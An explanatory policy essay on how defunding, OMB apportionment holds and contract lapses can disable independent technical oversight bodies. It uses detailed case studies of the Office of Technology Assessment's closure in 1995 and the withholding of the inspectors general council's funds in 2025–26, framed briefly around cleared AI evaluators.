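# Defunding and contract termination as levers against independent technical oversight, with lessons for cleared AI evaluators

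## How oversight bodies are paid, and who can stop the money

Independent technical oversight is the expert checking of a government programme or system by people who do not answer to those running it. In the United States, inspectors general, congressional research offices, advisory boards, scientists on contract and cleared AI evaluators all do this work. Cleared AI evaluators are outside teams whose staff may test AI systems using classified information. A government can stop an oversight body without changing the law by dismissing its leaders or by cutting off its money. A funding lever is a decision about money or contracts that can stop or weaken such a body while leaving its head and legal basis in place. For example, Congress gave its own Office of Technology Assessment no further budget in 1995, the Department of Defense let the contract of the JASON science advisers lapse in 2019,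 and in 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that trains and coordinates the inspectors general.

Dismissals drew more attention in 2025. In late January President Donald Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors government surveillance. In September a federal judge found that he had almost certainly broken the law by removing the inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice or specific reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she still declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission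 from dismissal at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, and the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Dismissing an overseer and cutting an oversight body's funding do different damage. When an inspector general is dismissed, the office keeps its budget, auditors and open cases, and a deputy can carry on the work. A board is more vulnerable to dismissals. The privacy board was left with one member and, without a quorum, could not take on new projects, according to *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* in the legal publication Just Security. A funding cut leaves the head in office and the statute in force, but nobody can pay the staff. Congress gets 30 days' notice before an inspector general is removed,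 but no comparable notice when an agency chooses not to renew an adviser's contract.

Removal law also covers only people who hold a government office. The Slaughter case concerned officials who issue binding rules, judge cases and sue in court. Most technical overseers do none of that, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies to them. This may hardly matter for the privacy board, because the federal appeals court in Washington found no words in the board's statute that limit dismissal. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the court suspended a lower court's order reinstating two members. The appeal was still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board. A scientist on contract holds no office, so their position depends entirely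 on the funding.

The appeals judges also argued, on democratic grounds, that a court cuts a link between voters and the person they elected when it shields appointees from the president. Much the same argument can be made about budgets, perhaps with more force, because the Constitution gives elected legislators the power to decide what the government spends.

### The path of one dollar

When Congress wants to fund a body that checks government systems, different people must make five decisions before the money reaches it.

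Funding begins with an authorising law, in which Congress creates the body or gives an existing agency the task. This law usually provides no money. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it (or Congress must override a veto), so the text and votes are public and any change is slow. In the summer of 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish the inspectors general's council and give its work to the White House budget office. The full House had still not scheduled the bill in late September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Advisers paid through contracts may have no authorising law of their own for an opponent to repeal.

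The appropriation comes next. It is the law that lets a body spend public money, usually for one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September). Congress again decides in public, though the line for a small office can be dropped from a very long bill without much debate. If Congress appropriates nothing, the body loses its funding when the old money runs out. That date is set in advance but in practice slips, because Congress commonly passes a stopgap law at the end of September and settles the final amounts between December and May, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* describes. For fiscal 2026, Congress finished only in April, more than halfway through the year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026). A small oversight body can therefore spend half a year not knowing whether it can afford the people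 it wants to hire, even if no one has cut its budget.

The third step is apportionment. Before an agency can draw on its appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, must release the money in portions, by period, by programme or both. The Antideficiency Act, the law against overspending, requires this to keep agencies from using up a year's money too early. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025) explains that the president holds this duty and has long delegated it to OMB. Under short stopgap laws, OMB generally apportions money for all agencies in one bulletin, according to its *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Otherwise it decides account by account. OMB's decisions bind the agency and can carry conditions, as the advocacy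 group Public Citizen stresses in *CREW v. OMB*, its page on a lawsuit over apportionment documents.

A delay here takes effect at once because agencies may not spend money that OMB has not released. In 2025, one federal fund for community lenders got its administrative money more than four months after Congress had provided it, compared with about two weeks the year before, according to *Trump Administration Abused Spending Safeguards to Advance Its Agenda*, from the left-leaning think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The fund does not do oversight, but a similar delay would badly hurt an oversight office with a few dozen staff and no reserves.

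Laws passed in 2022 and 2023 require OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days. In March 2025 it took the database down. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that the documents held sensitive and "predecisional" information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of Congress, replied that a legally binding decision cannot be predecisional, in an exchange that the Congressional Research Service recounts. That July a district judge, in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), told the government to stop violating the law. The appeals court then ordered the database restored, as NewsNation reported in *Appeals court orders Trump admin to restore public funding tracker*. The parties were still arguing the appeal in April 2026, as Public Citizen's *Appellees Brief* (2026) shows. Without the database, an overseer can tell that its money is late, but outsiders have a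 hard time finding out whether OMB held it back, or on what terms.

OMB may hold money back within an apportionment only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings made possible by changed requirements or greater efficiency, or when another law specifically allows it. The legal publication Lawfare, discussing money that OMB had held back this way, points out that disagreement with a programme is not a permitted reason.

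An impoundment is any executive action or inaction that withholds or delays money Congress has provided. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide to the 1974 law of that name, describes two lawful kinds. A deferral delays the money for one of the three reasons above, and it may not run past the end of the fiscal year. In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money, and a policy reason is enough. The president may then withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress has not passed a bill cancelling the money by then, the executive must release it to the agency. If the executive does not, the head of GAO may sue.

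An annual appropriation generally expires on 30 September unless the agency has committed it, so a 45-day hold that starts in late August can outlast the money. President Trump sent Congress one such request on 28 August 2025, with 33 days left in the fiscal year. GAO maintains that the act does not allow a hold to outlast the money, and that the money must be released while there is still time to commit it prudently.

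That commitment, the fourth step, is called an obligation, such as a signed contract, an order placed under one, or a salary the government now owes. The agency makes the decision, often through a contracting officer too junior to attract press attention. Outsiders can eventually look up most unclassified awards in federal databases, but almost no classified ones. A decision not to sign leaves no entry anywhere, and it takes effect as soon as the current contract or order runs out. The agency can also end a contract early, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, under a right called termination for convenience.

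Payment is the last step. The body sends an invoice or runs its payroll, an agency official approves the amount, and in most cases the Treasury sends the money. Almost nobody outside sees this. Withholding money at this step has the weakest legal basis, because a contractor who has done the work has a claim that a court will enforce, but that claim is little help to a small non-profit with salaries due in a few days.

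### A budget line or a contract

An outside body usually gets its money either from its own line in a congressional appropriation or from a contract with the agency it advises. A body with its own line does not have to please the officials whose programme it examines, but it must please legislators every year, and its funding is easy to find for anyone looking for cuts. Under a contract, the office that pays for the examination may also be its subject. There is still a fair argument for contracts, because officials who pay for advice tend to ask for advice they can use, and an agency that cannot stop paying has little control over the quality of the work.

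An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract is a standing agreement under which agencies order separate pieces of work. It fixes the terms and a ceiling, but the government promises to buy only a small minimum. An evaluator can therefore hold a contract with a ceiling of many millions of dollars and go a year without an order, even though no one has terminated the contract.

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a non-profit or university-run body with a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. The RAND Corporation and MITRE each run several. The long agreement lets a center keep specialists and clearances between projects, which is hard for ordinary contractors. However, the sponsoring agency may be the one whose systems need checking.

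A third arrangement, the no-year revolving fund, falls somewhere between the budget line and the contract. The fund takes in payments, for instance from the agencies a body serves, and keeps its balance from year to year, so the money does not expire with the fiscal year. This makes it the safest of the three against a lapse on 30 September, but it does not protect the body from OMB, which also apportions such accounts unless they are exempt. OMB's rulebook for agencies, *Section 120—Apportionment Process* (2025), covers both the exemptions and the treatment of no-year money.

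### Judging a case

The same six questions can be put to every cut.

- Who decided? A recorded vote needs hundreds of people, while a lapse may need only one official who does nothing.
- What reason did they give? A reason that someone stated beforehand counts for more than one that a spokesman supplied after reporters called.
- How large was the saving? It helps to compare it with the cost of the programmes the body was checking, as well as with the body's own budget.
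- What work was under way? An unfinished study of the very office that made the cut is worth knowing about, though a busy overseer always has something unfinished on somebody.
- Did anyone else take over the function? Another office may inherit the task without the staff, the access or the independence.
- Did the body come back, and if so, with the same people and the same freedom to choose its subjects?

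Good answers to all six questions can still leave the motive unproven. The two privacy board members who sued alleged that the sole purpose of their removal was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public in the dark. The appeals court suspended the ruling in their favor without deciding whether that was true, because it based its reasoning on the president's power to remove them rather than his purpose.

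Motives are even harder to establish when money is delayed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities noted that the administration had also asked Congress for severe cuts to the community lenders' fund, and that OMB released the fund's administrative money one day after 26 senators of both parties complained about delays. The think tank called a deliberate attempt to starve the fund a "clear possibility". That wording seems about right, because the timing fits both a deliberate attempt and a slow review that the senators' letter sped up.

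A budget cut can also be an ordinary attempt to save money. Presidents withhold funds to reduce costs, because circumstances have changed, or over policy, and legislators trim budgets for the same reasons every year. Some advisory bodies outlive their use, duplicate another office's work, or write reports that few people read. If an overseer loses a tenth of its budget in a year when every office around it does too, the cut needs little explanation. Whatever the reason for the cut, the overseer's unfinished inspections stay unfinished unless someone else completes them.

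## Zeroing an appropriation: the Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 by ending its funding. In the annual law that pays for the legislative branch, legislators gave the office only a final sum to wind up its affairs. They never repealed the 1972 act that created it. The agencies whose programmes the OTA examined had no part in the decision.

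### What the office did and what it cost

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that most of the government's technical experts answered to the president. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees weighing a new scientific programme too often relied on testimony from the people who had conceived it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (last updated April 2020) presents the office as the answer to such complaints. The 1972 act required any executive agency to supply information that the office's analysts requested.

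A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office. Each party held half of each chamber's seats, regardless of which had the majority. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board chose the director for a term of up to six years. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member. The analysts laid out Congress's options and the likely effects of each, without recommending one.

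Over more than two decades the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. One study examined the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers. Representative James Walsh, a New York Republican, credited the study with helping to save $368 million, enough to fund the office for about 17 years at its last budget. But he was defending the office during a budget fight, and nobody can say how much of that money the agency would have saved without the study.

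The office had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees in fiscal 1995, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The law capped its staff at 143. The numbers probably differ because the office began including contractors in its reported total in 1992, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The office received about 1 percent of the legislative branch bill, which was itself 0.12 percent of federal spending. That was roughly $15 of every million dollars the government spent.

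### Three House votes, one Senate vote and a conference

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995, and their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. By March, Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of that budget, had announced that he meant to end the office's funding. In June, his House counterpart, Ron Packard of California, brought to the floor a bill with no money for the office.

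On 21 June 1995, Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, moved to restore $18.6 million for the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the office's board, offered a substitute that would give $15 million to the Congressional Research Service to absorb the office. The House voted 228 to 201 to replace the text of Fazio's amendment with Houghton's, then rejected the amended version by 214 votes to 213 (Congressional Record, 1995).

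Democrats immediately protested that two of their members had been standing at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out when the chair closed the vote. The chair denied it. The next day the Republican majority leader, Dick Armey, maintained that the vote had been proper but admitted that many members felt "their victory had been snatched from them". AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that party leaders agreed to void the result. The House voted again on 22 June and passed the amendment 220 to 204.

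The Congressional Research Service's history incorrectly states that the amendment to transfer money and staff "was not passed". The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) has the full roll call of the repeated vote, followed by the words "the amendment, as amended, was agreed to". The history even quotes a Senate committee report that objects to the House's adoption of the amendment. The mistake may come from the first count, which the House threw out.

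Houghton's rescue also gave its opponents an argument, because it took about $16.6 million from the Library of Congress to avoid adding to the bill's total. The Librarian telephoned Packard twice to object, and Packard could then warn members that saving the office would eliminate 306 Library jobs and a quarter of the Library's cataloguing. Fazio replied that negotiators could repay the Library later, because the bill was still $26 million under its spending limit. Anyone who tries to save a small office with its own budget line is likely to face the same problem, since the money has to come from another institution that also has supporters.

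The office also had defenders in both parties in the Senate. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, and five co-sponsors, including the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, proposed $15 million for it and a plan to merge it with GAO (then the General Accounting Office) and the Government Printing Office by 2002. The Senate rejected the proposal on 20 July by 54 votes to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reported in *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) that senators technically voted to table the proposal, which means to set it aside without a direct vote on its merits.

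The House bill provided $15 million to continue the office's functions, while the Senate bill closed the office. A conference committee of members from both chambers had to reconcile the two. Such committees usually seek a compromise, but it is hard to compromise between keeping an office and closing it. Nearly all the Republicans likely to sit on the committee had voted against the office. Packard, who had lost the vote in the House, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reported that the negotiators agreed on 27 July to end the office.

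That agreement nearly settled the matter, because each chamber must accept or reject a conference report as a whole, without amendments. The $2.18 billion bill also paid for members' own staff, the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress. A representative who had voted for the office in June could vote to save it in September only by voting against the entire bill.

The Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September shows little remaining resistance to closing the office. Each side had ten minutes to speak. Jim Moran, a Virginia Democrat, opposed the bill partly because it closed the office. But Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat who had voted to keep the office in June, said he would support a legislative branch bill for the first time in his four years in Congress. He named the cut to the office among the "tough choices" that had persuaded him.

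The last obstacle to closing the office was a presidential veto. Representative David Obey told the House that President Bill Clinton had threatened to veto the bill if it reached him before Congress had settled the rest of the budget. The threat had little to do with the office and did not save it. Congress provided $3.6 million for the closure, so the first-year saving was closer to $18 million than to the $22 million that Packard announced.

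### The case against the office

Packard mainly argued that the office duplicated work available elsewhere. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service had a science division, that GAO had scientists, and that Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or hire private firms. The complaint was old and bipartisan. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, said colleagues kept telling him that the office repeated other agencies' studies. He added that they thought the studies mediocre, and that most of them gathered dust in a warehouse.

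OTA's defenders answered that the other agencies did different work. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests. The engineering professor Jon Peha argued in 2006 that the National Academies usually assemble experts to agree on a recommendation, whereas many members want to see the options and choose for themselves.

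The rest of Packard's bill makes the duplication argument look even weaker. It gave the Congressional Research Service no increase and cut GAO by 15 percent, the first step in a 25 percent cut over two years. (Bill Thomas, who chaired the committee that oversaw House operations, said that GAO had itself recommended the 25 percent.) The agencies taking over the office's work would therefore have had to do it with the same money or less. Although the Senate Appropriations Committee wanted the office closed, it also rejected the idea that the Congressional Research Service could absorb it. It found the purposes and methods of the two bodies "quite different" and expected a merger to harm the research service.

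Slowness was a fairer complaint, and friends of the office made it too. A full assessment often took 18 months or more because the analysts consulted widely and sent drafts out for review. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often came well after Congress had decided. Supporters replied that members did not have to wait for the final report, since the analysts gave briefings, testimony and interim papers along the way. For example, Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on the office's board, already had preliminary results from a study of what it would cost telephone companies to open their networks to lawful wiretaps.

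Packard also complained that the office had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had abandoned after spending billions of dollars. He conceded that he could not blame the loss on the lack of a report. His complaint still has some merit, because an overseer that does not study the largest science project of its time leaves Congress without help where the most money is at stake.

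In 1979, senators had heard that many of the office's contracts ran over budget or behind schedule. The office explained that it hired contractors before a study's scope was settled and changed the contracts as the questions became clearer. The argument over cost was simpler by 1995, when Packard wanted to save the $18 million that Fazio's amendment would have restored and thought Congress should start cutting with its own agencies.

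The most serious charge was bias. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro accused the office of concentrating on subjects that interested Senator Edward Kennedy and reaching conclusions that suited him. The accusations intensified in 1984, after the office published a study of President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In the study, the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, doubted that the shield could work as promised.

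The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, responded that year with *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length. The paper was more mixed than its reputation suggests. Heritage called the office's function important because Congress needed analysis that did not come from industry, lobbyists or the executive, and it judged the office's quality controls to be "as careful and complete as those of its sister agencies". But it accused at least one division of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis, and it objected that the study had disclosed highly sensitive information. Heritage wanted Congress to review the office's procedures, especially for papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, but it did not call for the office to be closed.

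Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy. Jack Gibbons, the office's director, then asked three outside analysts to review it, and they praised the study and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to strategic defence, so their review did not persuade the critics. The programme's experts, for their part, had an obvious interest in defending it. Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's missile defence work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic representative, said in 2016 that the office's analysts had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had reported it.

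Some criticism of the office's objectivity concerned more than partisan bias. In a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, Richard Sclove argued that analysts make value judgments as soon as they decide which effects of a technology to study, so the office misled readers by seeming to offer purely objective analysis. An evenly split board can stop one party from choosing all the subjects, but it cannot remove those judgments. It also did not reassure everyone in a Congress where Democrats had held the House since the office was founded.

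### Punishment or symbol

The missile defence quarrel is the best evidence that Congress closed the office because of its findings. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, Republicans opposed reviving the office mainly because they thought it had been biased. Packard told the House in 1995 that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly" opposed the rescue, but gave no reason beyond the harm to the Library of Congress.

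The timing does not fit this explanation well, however, because the quarrel was eleven years old by 1995. Congress had raised the office's staff cap from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began in October 1984, a few months after the missile study came out and while Republicans controlled the Senate. It probably would not have let the office grow then if the study had made the office intolerable.

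The office's opponents in 1995 also spoke well of its work. "I admit OTA has done a good job," Packard said, and he called its staff "solid professionals". He came closest to alleging bias when he said the office had spread into areas beyond science. Several of its warmest defenders were senior Republicans, including Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, and Curt Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research. The office's unfinished studies covered weapons proliferation, air traffic control, the human genome and the cleanup of nuclear waste, and none stands out as one that the leadership needed to stop.

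Executive officials do not seem to have wanted OTA closed either. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that Skip Johns, of the White House science office, called the closure a "shortsighted act". His comment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gibbons had left OTA in 1993 to run that office.

There is more direct evidence that the cut was symbolic. In his prepared remarks Packard called the bill "an important occasion in a symbolic sense", because Congress was applying to itself the restraint it wanted from the rest of the government. The same bill ended a subsidy for flags flown over the Capitol, closed a warehouse and gave up a parking lot. None of these cuts could reduce the deficit much, but closing a whole agency was easy to explain to voters. In February 1995 *Congressional Quarterly* had called the office "the sacrificial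 lamb of the legislative branch" and said that it had no large constituency to protect it, "so it's an easy kill".

I'd-rather-not-have-it distrust and easy symbolism can work together, and they probably did.

Years of complaints about bias had weakened Republican support for the office, which made it easier to eliminate. But the record of 1995 supports the symbolic explanation much better than the claim that Congress was punishing a particular finding. This is little comfort to an overseer. The vote was not about the quality of the office's work, so neither careful work nor praise from its opponents saved it.

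### A law without money

The 1972 act has no expiry date, and the law that ended the office's funding did not repeal it. That law provided for the office's "orderly closure", mentioned its "abolition", and disposed of its computers, library and photocopiers. The office has no staff, but federal law still provides for it to have a board with subpoena power and a director with a set salary.

Congress could therefore reopen the office by funding it in an appropriations bill. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might also want to state its intention to do so, given the earlier talk of abolition. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a board, which would have to find a director, who would have to hire the staff. Congress has revived another agency that lost its funding in 1995, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how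 federal agencies conduct their business. Congress restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

Supporters of the technology office have not managed to revive it. Holt introduced a bill to re-establish it in 2001 and found 87 co-sponsors from both parties, but the House Science Committee never held a hearing. In 2004 he made a more modest request, for $30 million so that GAO could do technology assessments. AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reported that the House refused by 252 votes to 115. That vote is a poor measure of support for the old office, because none of the money would have gone to it. Holt also had to take the money from the Capitol's maintenance office and the Government Printing Office, much as Houghton had taken it from the Library.

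Jack Kingston, the Georgia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee by then, was the only member to speak against Holt. He argued that thousands of people at GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do such studies, and that Congress had not suffered from losing the office. He also put the savings since 1995 at $274 million. Nine years at the office's last budget would come to about $198 million, so he must have assumed that the budget would have grown considerably. His figure also leaves out anything the office's advice might have saved.

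An amendment from seven Democrats to bring the office back also failed on the House floor in June 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019, with Democrats in the majority, the House passed $6 million for a restart, but the money was dropped from the final law in negotiations, as it had been in 1995 after a House majority voted for it.

By then, the length of the closure had become an argument against reopening the office. Congress had commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on how government is run, to study Congress's need for scientific advice. The academy's panel did not evaluate a revival because Congress had spent almost two decades giving the work of technology assessment to GAO. Michael McCord, a member of the panel, told legislators that a revival would not be a terrible idea,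 but he doubted that support for it would last, given that Congress had declined to revive the office for 25 years.

### GAO takes over, slowly

Packard had promised that other agencies would carry on essential work. At first none of them really did. Congress briefly requested more studies from the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level. The Congressional Research Service spread many of its science analysts among other divisions in 1999. Its managers thought this improved their work, while Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it diluted the service's ability to cover science policy.

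In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot technology assessment. GAO published the report, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, in November 2002, seven years after the vote to close OTA. Congress provided $2.5 million for GAO's technology assessments for fiscal 2008, and in 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140, close to the legal cap on OTA's staff.

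By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments in 18 years. OTA had produced around 50 publications a year, but many were short papers, so the figures are not directly comparable. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, found that GAO's reports offered few policy options, which had been OTA's speciality. In a 2018 editorial, the *Washington Post* expressed concern that GAO, an agency built around audits and investigations, lacked a large permanent staff of subject experts whom legislators could get to know.

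GAO gives its technology analysts some protection that OTA lacked. They belong to an agency with thousands of employees, a strong reputation, and work that many committees depend on, so nobody can close their team by deleting a single line from a bill. But they are also exposed to cuts in GAO's overall budget.

The bill that closed OTA also cut GAO's budget by $75 million. Another cut of that size would leave GAO to decide which work to give up. Its technology assessments would be vulnerable because, as of 2020, Congress had never written them into GAO's governing law. They were based on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, so GAO could shrink the team that produces them without a vote in Congress.

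## Withholding money already provided: the inspectors general council, 2025 and 2026

OMB closed the inspectors general council for 48 days by declining to apportion its funds. The council had more than $27 million in its account but could not spend it. OMB did this without any vote, whereas Congress had needed four floor votes and a conference committee to end its technology office's funding thirty years earlier.

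Congress created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) in 2008 to handle the work that inspectors general have in common. The council sets standards for their audits and investigations, arranges for offices to review one another, trains their staff and suggests candidates for vacant posts, but does not audit agencies itself. It runs Oversight.gov, a public library of more than 30,000 inspector general reports, and its Integrity Committee receives complaints about inspectors general themselves. The council also provides technical help. In April 2025, its technology committee published a toolkit for building a cyber range, a closed network where auditors can practise testing an agency's defences, according to CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report*.

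By law, OMB's deputy director for management is the council's executive chair, although an elected inspector general leads it from day to day.

### A fund that a shutdown need not touch

The council planned to spend $22.5 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, it requested only $1.85 million of that directly from Congress, for Oversight.gov and data analysis. Most of the council's income, about $15.3 million a year, comes from its 72 member offices. Each office includes its share in its own budget request and passes the money on once Congress provides it. Tuition fees bring in another two or three million dollars.

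Members usually pay in the second half of one fiscal year for the council's work in the next, so by 30 September the account should hold a full year's running costs plus an emergency reserve. The money sits in a no-year revolving fund. When annual appropriations lapse and the government shuts down, the council can keep working on money its members have already paid.

OMB must still apportion the fund, but for years that was a formality. OMB approved the council's money for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025 in September, 6 to 24 days before the year began, according to the approval dates on *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a page on OpenOMB, a site that republishes OMB's apportionment files.

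### Forty-eight days

On 26 September 2025, OMB told the council it would receive no apportionment for fiscal 2026. The council wrote to Congress the next day that OMB had made a "policy decision".

Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, wrote to Vought, the OMB director, on 29 September. They asked who had made the decision, on what legal authority, and when OMB would release the money (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 2025). OMB staff had indicated that the decision might be part of a review of the council. The senators offered to work on reforms but saw no reason why a review required the council to close.

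OMB partly relented within days. It had also withheld money from the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a part of the council that looks for fraud in pandemic spending. Only that summer, Congress had extended the committee to 2034 and given it $88 million. OMB now released $5 million, enough to fund the committee until the end of December, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *OMB Releases $5 Million for PRAC Following Push by Grassley, Collins* (2025).

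The rest of the council closed on 1 October. It furloughed its staff, stopped its training and suspended the Integrity Committee. A notice on Oversight.gov gave the reason as "a lack of apportionment of funds". The council also hosted websites for 28 inspector general offices, including the hotlines whistleblowers use to report misconduct. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee listed the offices for the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission among the 28.

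Reports differ on how many of those sites went down. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, found the notice on all 28. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* reported that at least 15 went offline. Many offices quickly put up temporary sites, so the counts may differ because the two outlets checked at different times. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee also published a page of hotlines.

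OMB's decision cut off the council's money but did not affect the budgets of the individual inspectors general, which are separate. Offices that relied on annual appropriations were also hit by a 43-day government shutdown that began the same day in October, and some lost staff in separate cuts. The council's members lost a year of services that they had largely paid for in advance, and for seven weeks they received almost none.

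The harm is hard to measure. The closure did not stop the audits and investigations of individual offices. That work produced the potential savings of about $309 billion that inspectors general reported over four years, a figure cited by the groups that later sued OMB. The closure hurt training more directly. The council's courses and events had drawn more than 10,600 enrolments in fiscal 2024, though the council can reschedule courses.

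The Integrity Committee received 1,508 complaints about inspectors general in the six months to March 2026, compared with 3,471 communications in the whole of fiscal 2024. That is about an eighth below the 2024 rate, a smaller drop than one might expect given that the committee's online form was unavailable for a quarter of the period. Some people evidently waited or found another route, but nobody can count those who found the form unavailable and gave up.

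On 18 November, six days after the shutdown ended, OMB released $4,287,000. Grassley and Collins welcomed the reversal and noted that they had pressed for it. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group that has sued OMB over its apportionment records, stressed a different cause, the ban on agency layoffs until 30 January 2026 in the law that ended the shutdown. CREW made this point in its *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which other groups also signed.

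The terms of the release fit CREW's explanation well. The council could use the money only for salaries and expenses or for legally required payments, and only through 30 January. Nearly all of its money was in a fund that was not subject to the stopgap law's deadline. The senators' pressure may also have mattered, since OMB had released the pandemic committee's money soon after their letter.

### How much did OMB withhold?

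Outsiders can answer this question only because the courts had made OMB restore its apportionment database. CREW (2025) dates the restoration to 19 August 2025, about five weeks before OMB told the council it would get nothing.

The file that OMB (2025) posted for 18 November lists the approving official as the program associate director for housing, Treasury and commerce, a political appointee. According to OpenOMB, the official split the account's $27,561,000 between two lines. The council got its $4,287,000 on a line for the first quarter, and the other $23,274,000 went on a line labelled "Apportioned in FY 2027".

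Despite its label, that line did not permit the council to spend the money in 2027. OMB's last file for fiscal 2025 had assigned $27.9 million to fiscal 2026 in the same way, but on 1 October the council could not spend any of it.

OMB revised the apportionment three times over the next seven months. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, with the approval dates from CREW's letter.

| Approved | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Assigned to fiscal 2027 |
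|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 4.29 | none | none | none | 23.27 |
| 29 January 2026 | 4.29 | 3.07 | none | none | 22.14 |
| 19 March 2026 | 5.24 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 0 | 37.22 |
| 10 June 2026 | 5.24 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 2.20 | 36.42 |

In the table, the sum assigned to 2027 rose by $15 million in March because OMB had just added about $18 million in expected payments, not because it had taken that much away from the council. OpenOMB's copy of the March file shows that the council expected to collect these payments later in the year, mostly for its work in the next one. The first-quarter figure also rose in March, by $952,470, after the quarter was over. That increase almost certainly records stopgap money that the council had already received automatically. It is exactly 33.42 percent of the council's $2.85 million direct appropriation for the previous year, which matches the share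 of a year that falls between 1 October and 30 January.

By June 2026 the account had $55.4 million, including money that the council still expected to collect. OpenOMB shows $14.36 million for the council's operations over four quarters, $4.6 million for data analysis that the council had to pass on to the pandemic committee, and $36.4 million carried forward to fiscal 2027. Not all of the $36.4 million should be counted as withheld, because the fund collects its money a year ahead and always has a large balance. OpenOMB shows that in fiscal 2025, before the dispute, OMB made about $19.0 million of $46.9 million available and carried the other 59 percent forward. The share carried forward in June 2026 was only moderately higher, at 66 percent.

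The council's own budget request is a better test. It projected that the fund would hold $19.0 million at the end of fiscal 2026, $17.4 million less than OMB's June figure. About $9.3 million of the difference is there because the fund had more money than the council had expected, partly because it began the year with a larger balance. The other $8.1 million is spending that the council had planned but OMB's limits did not allow.

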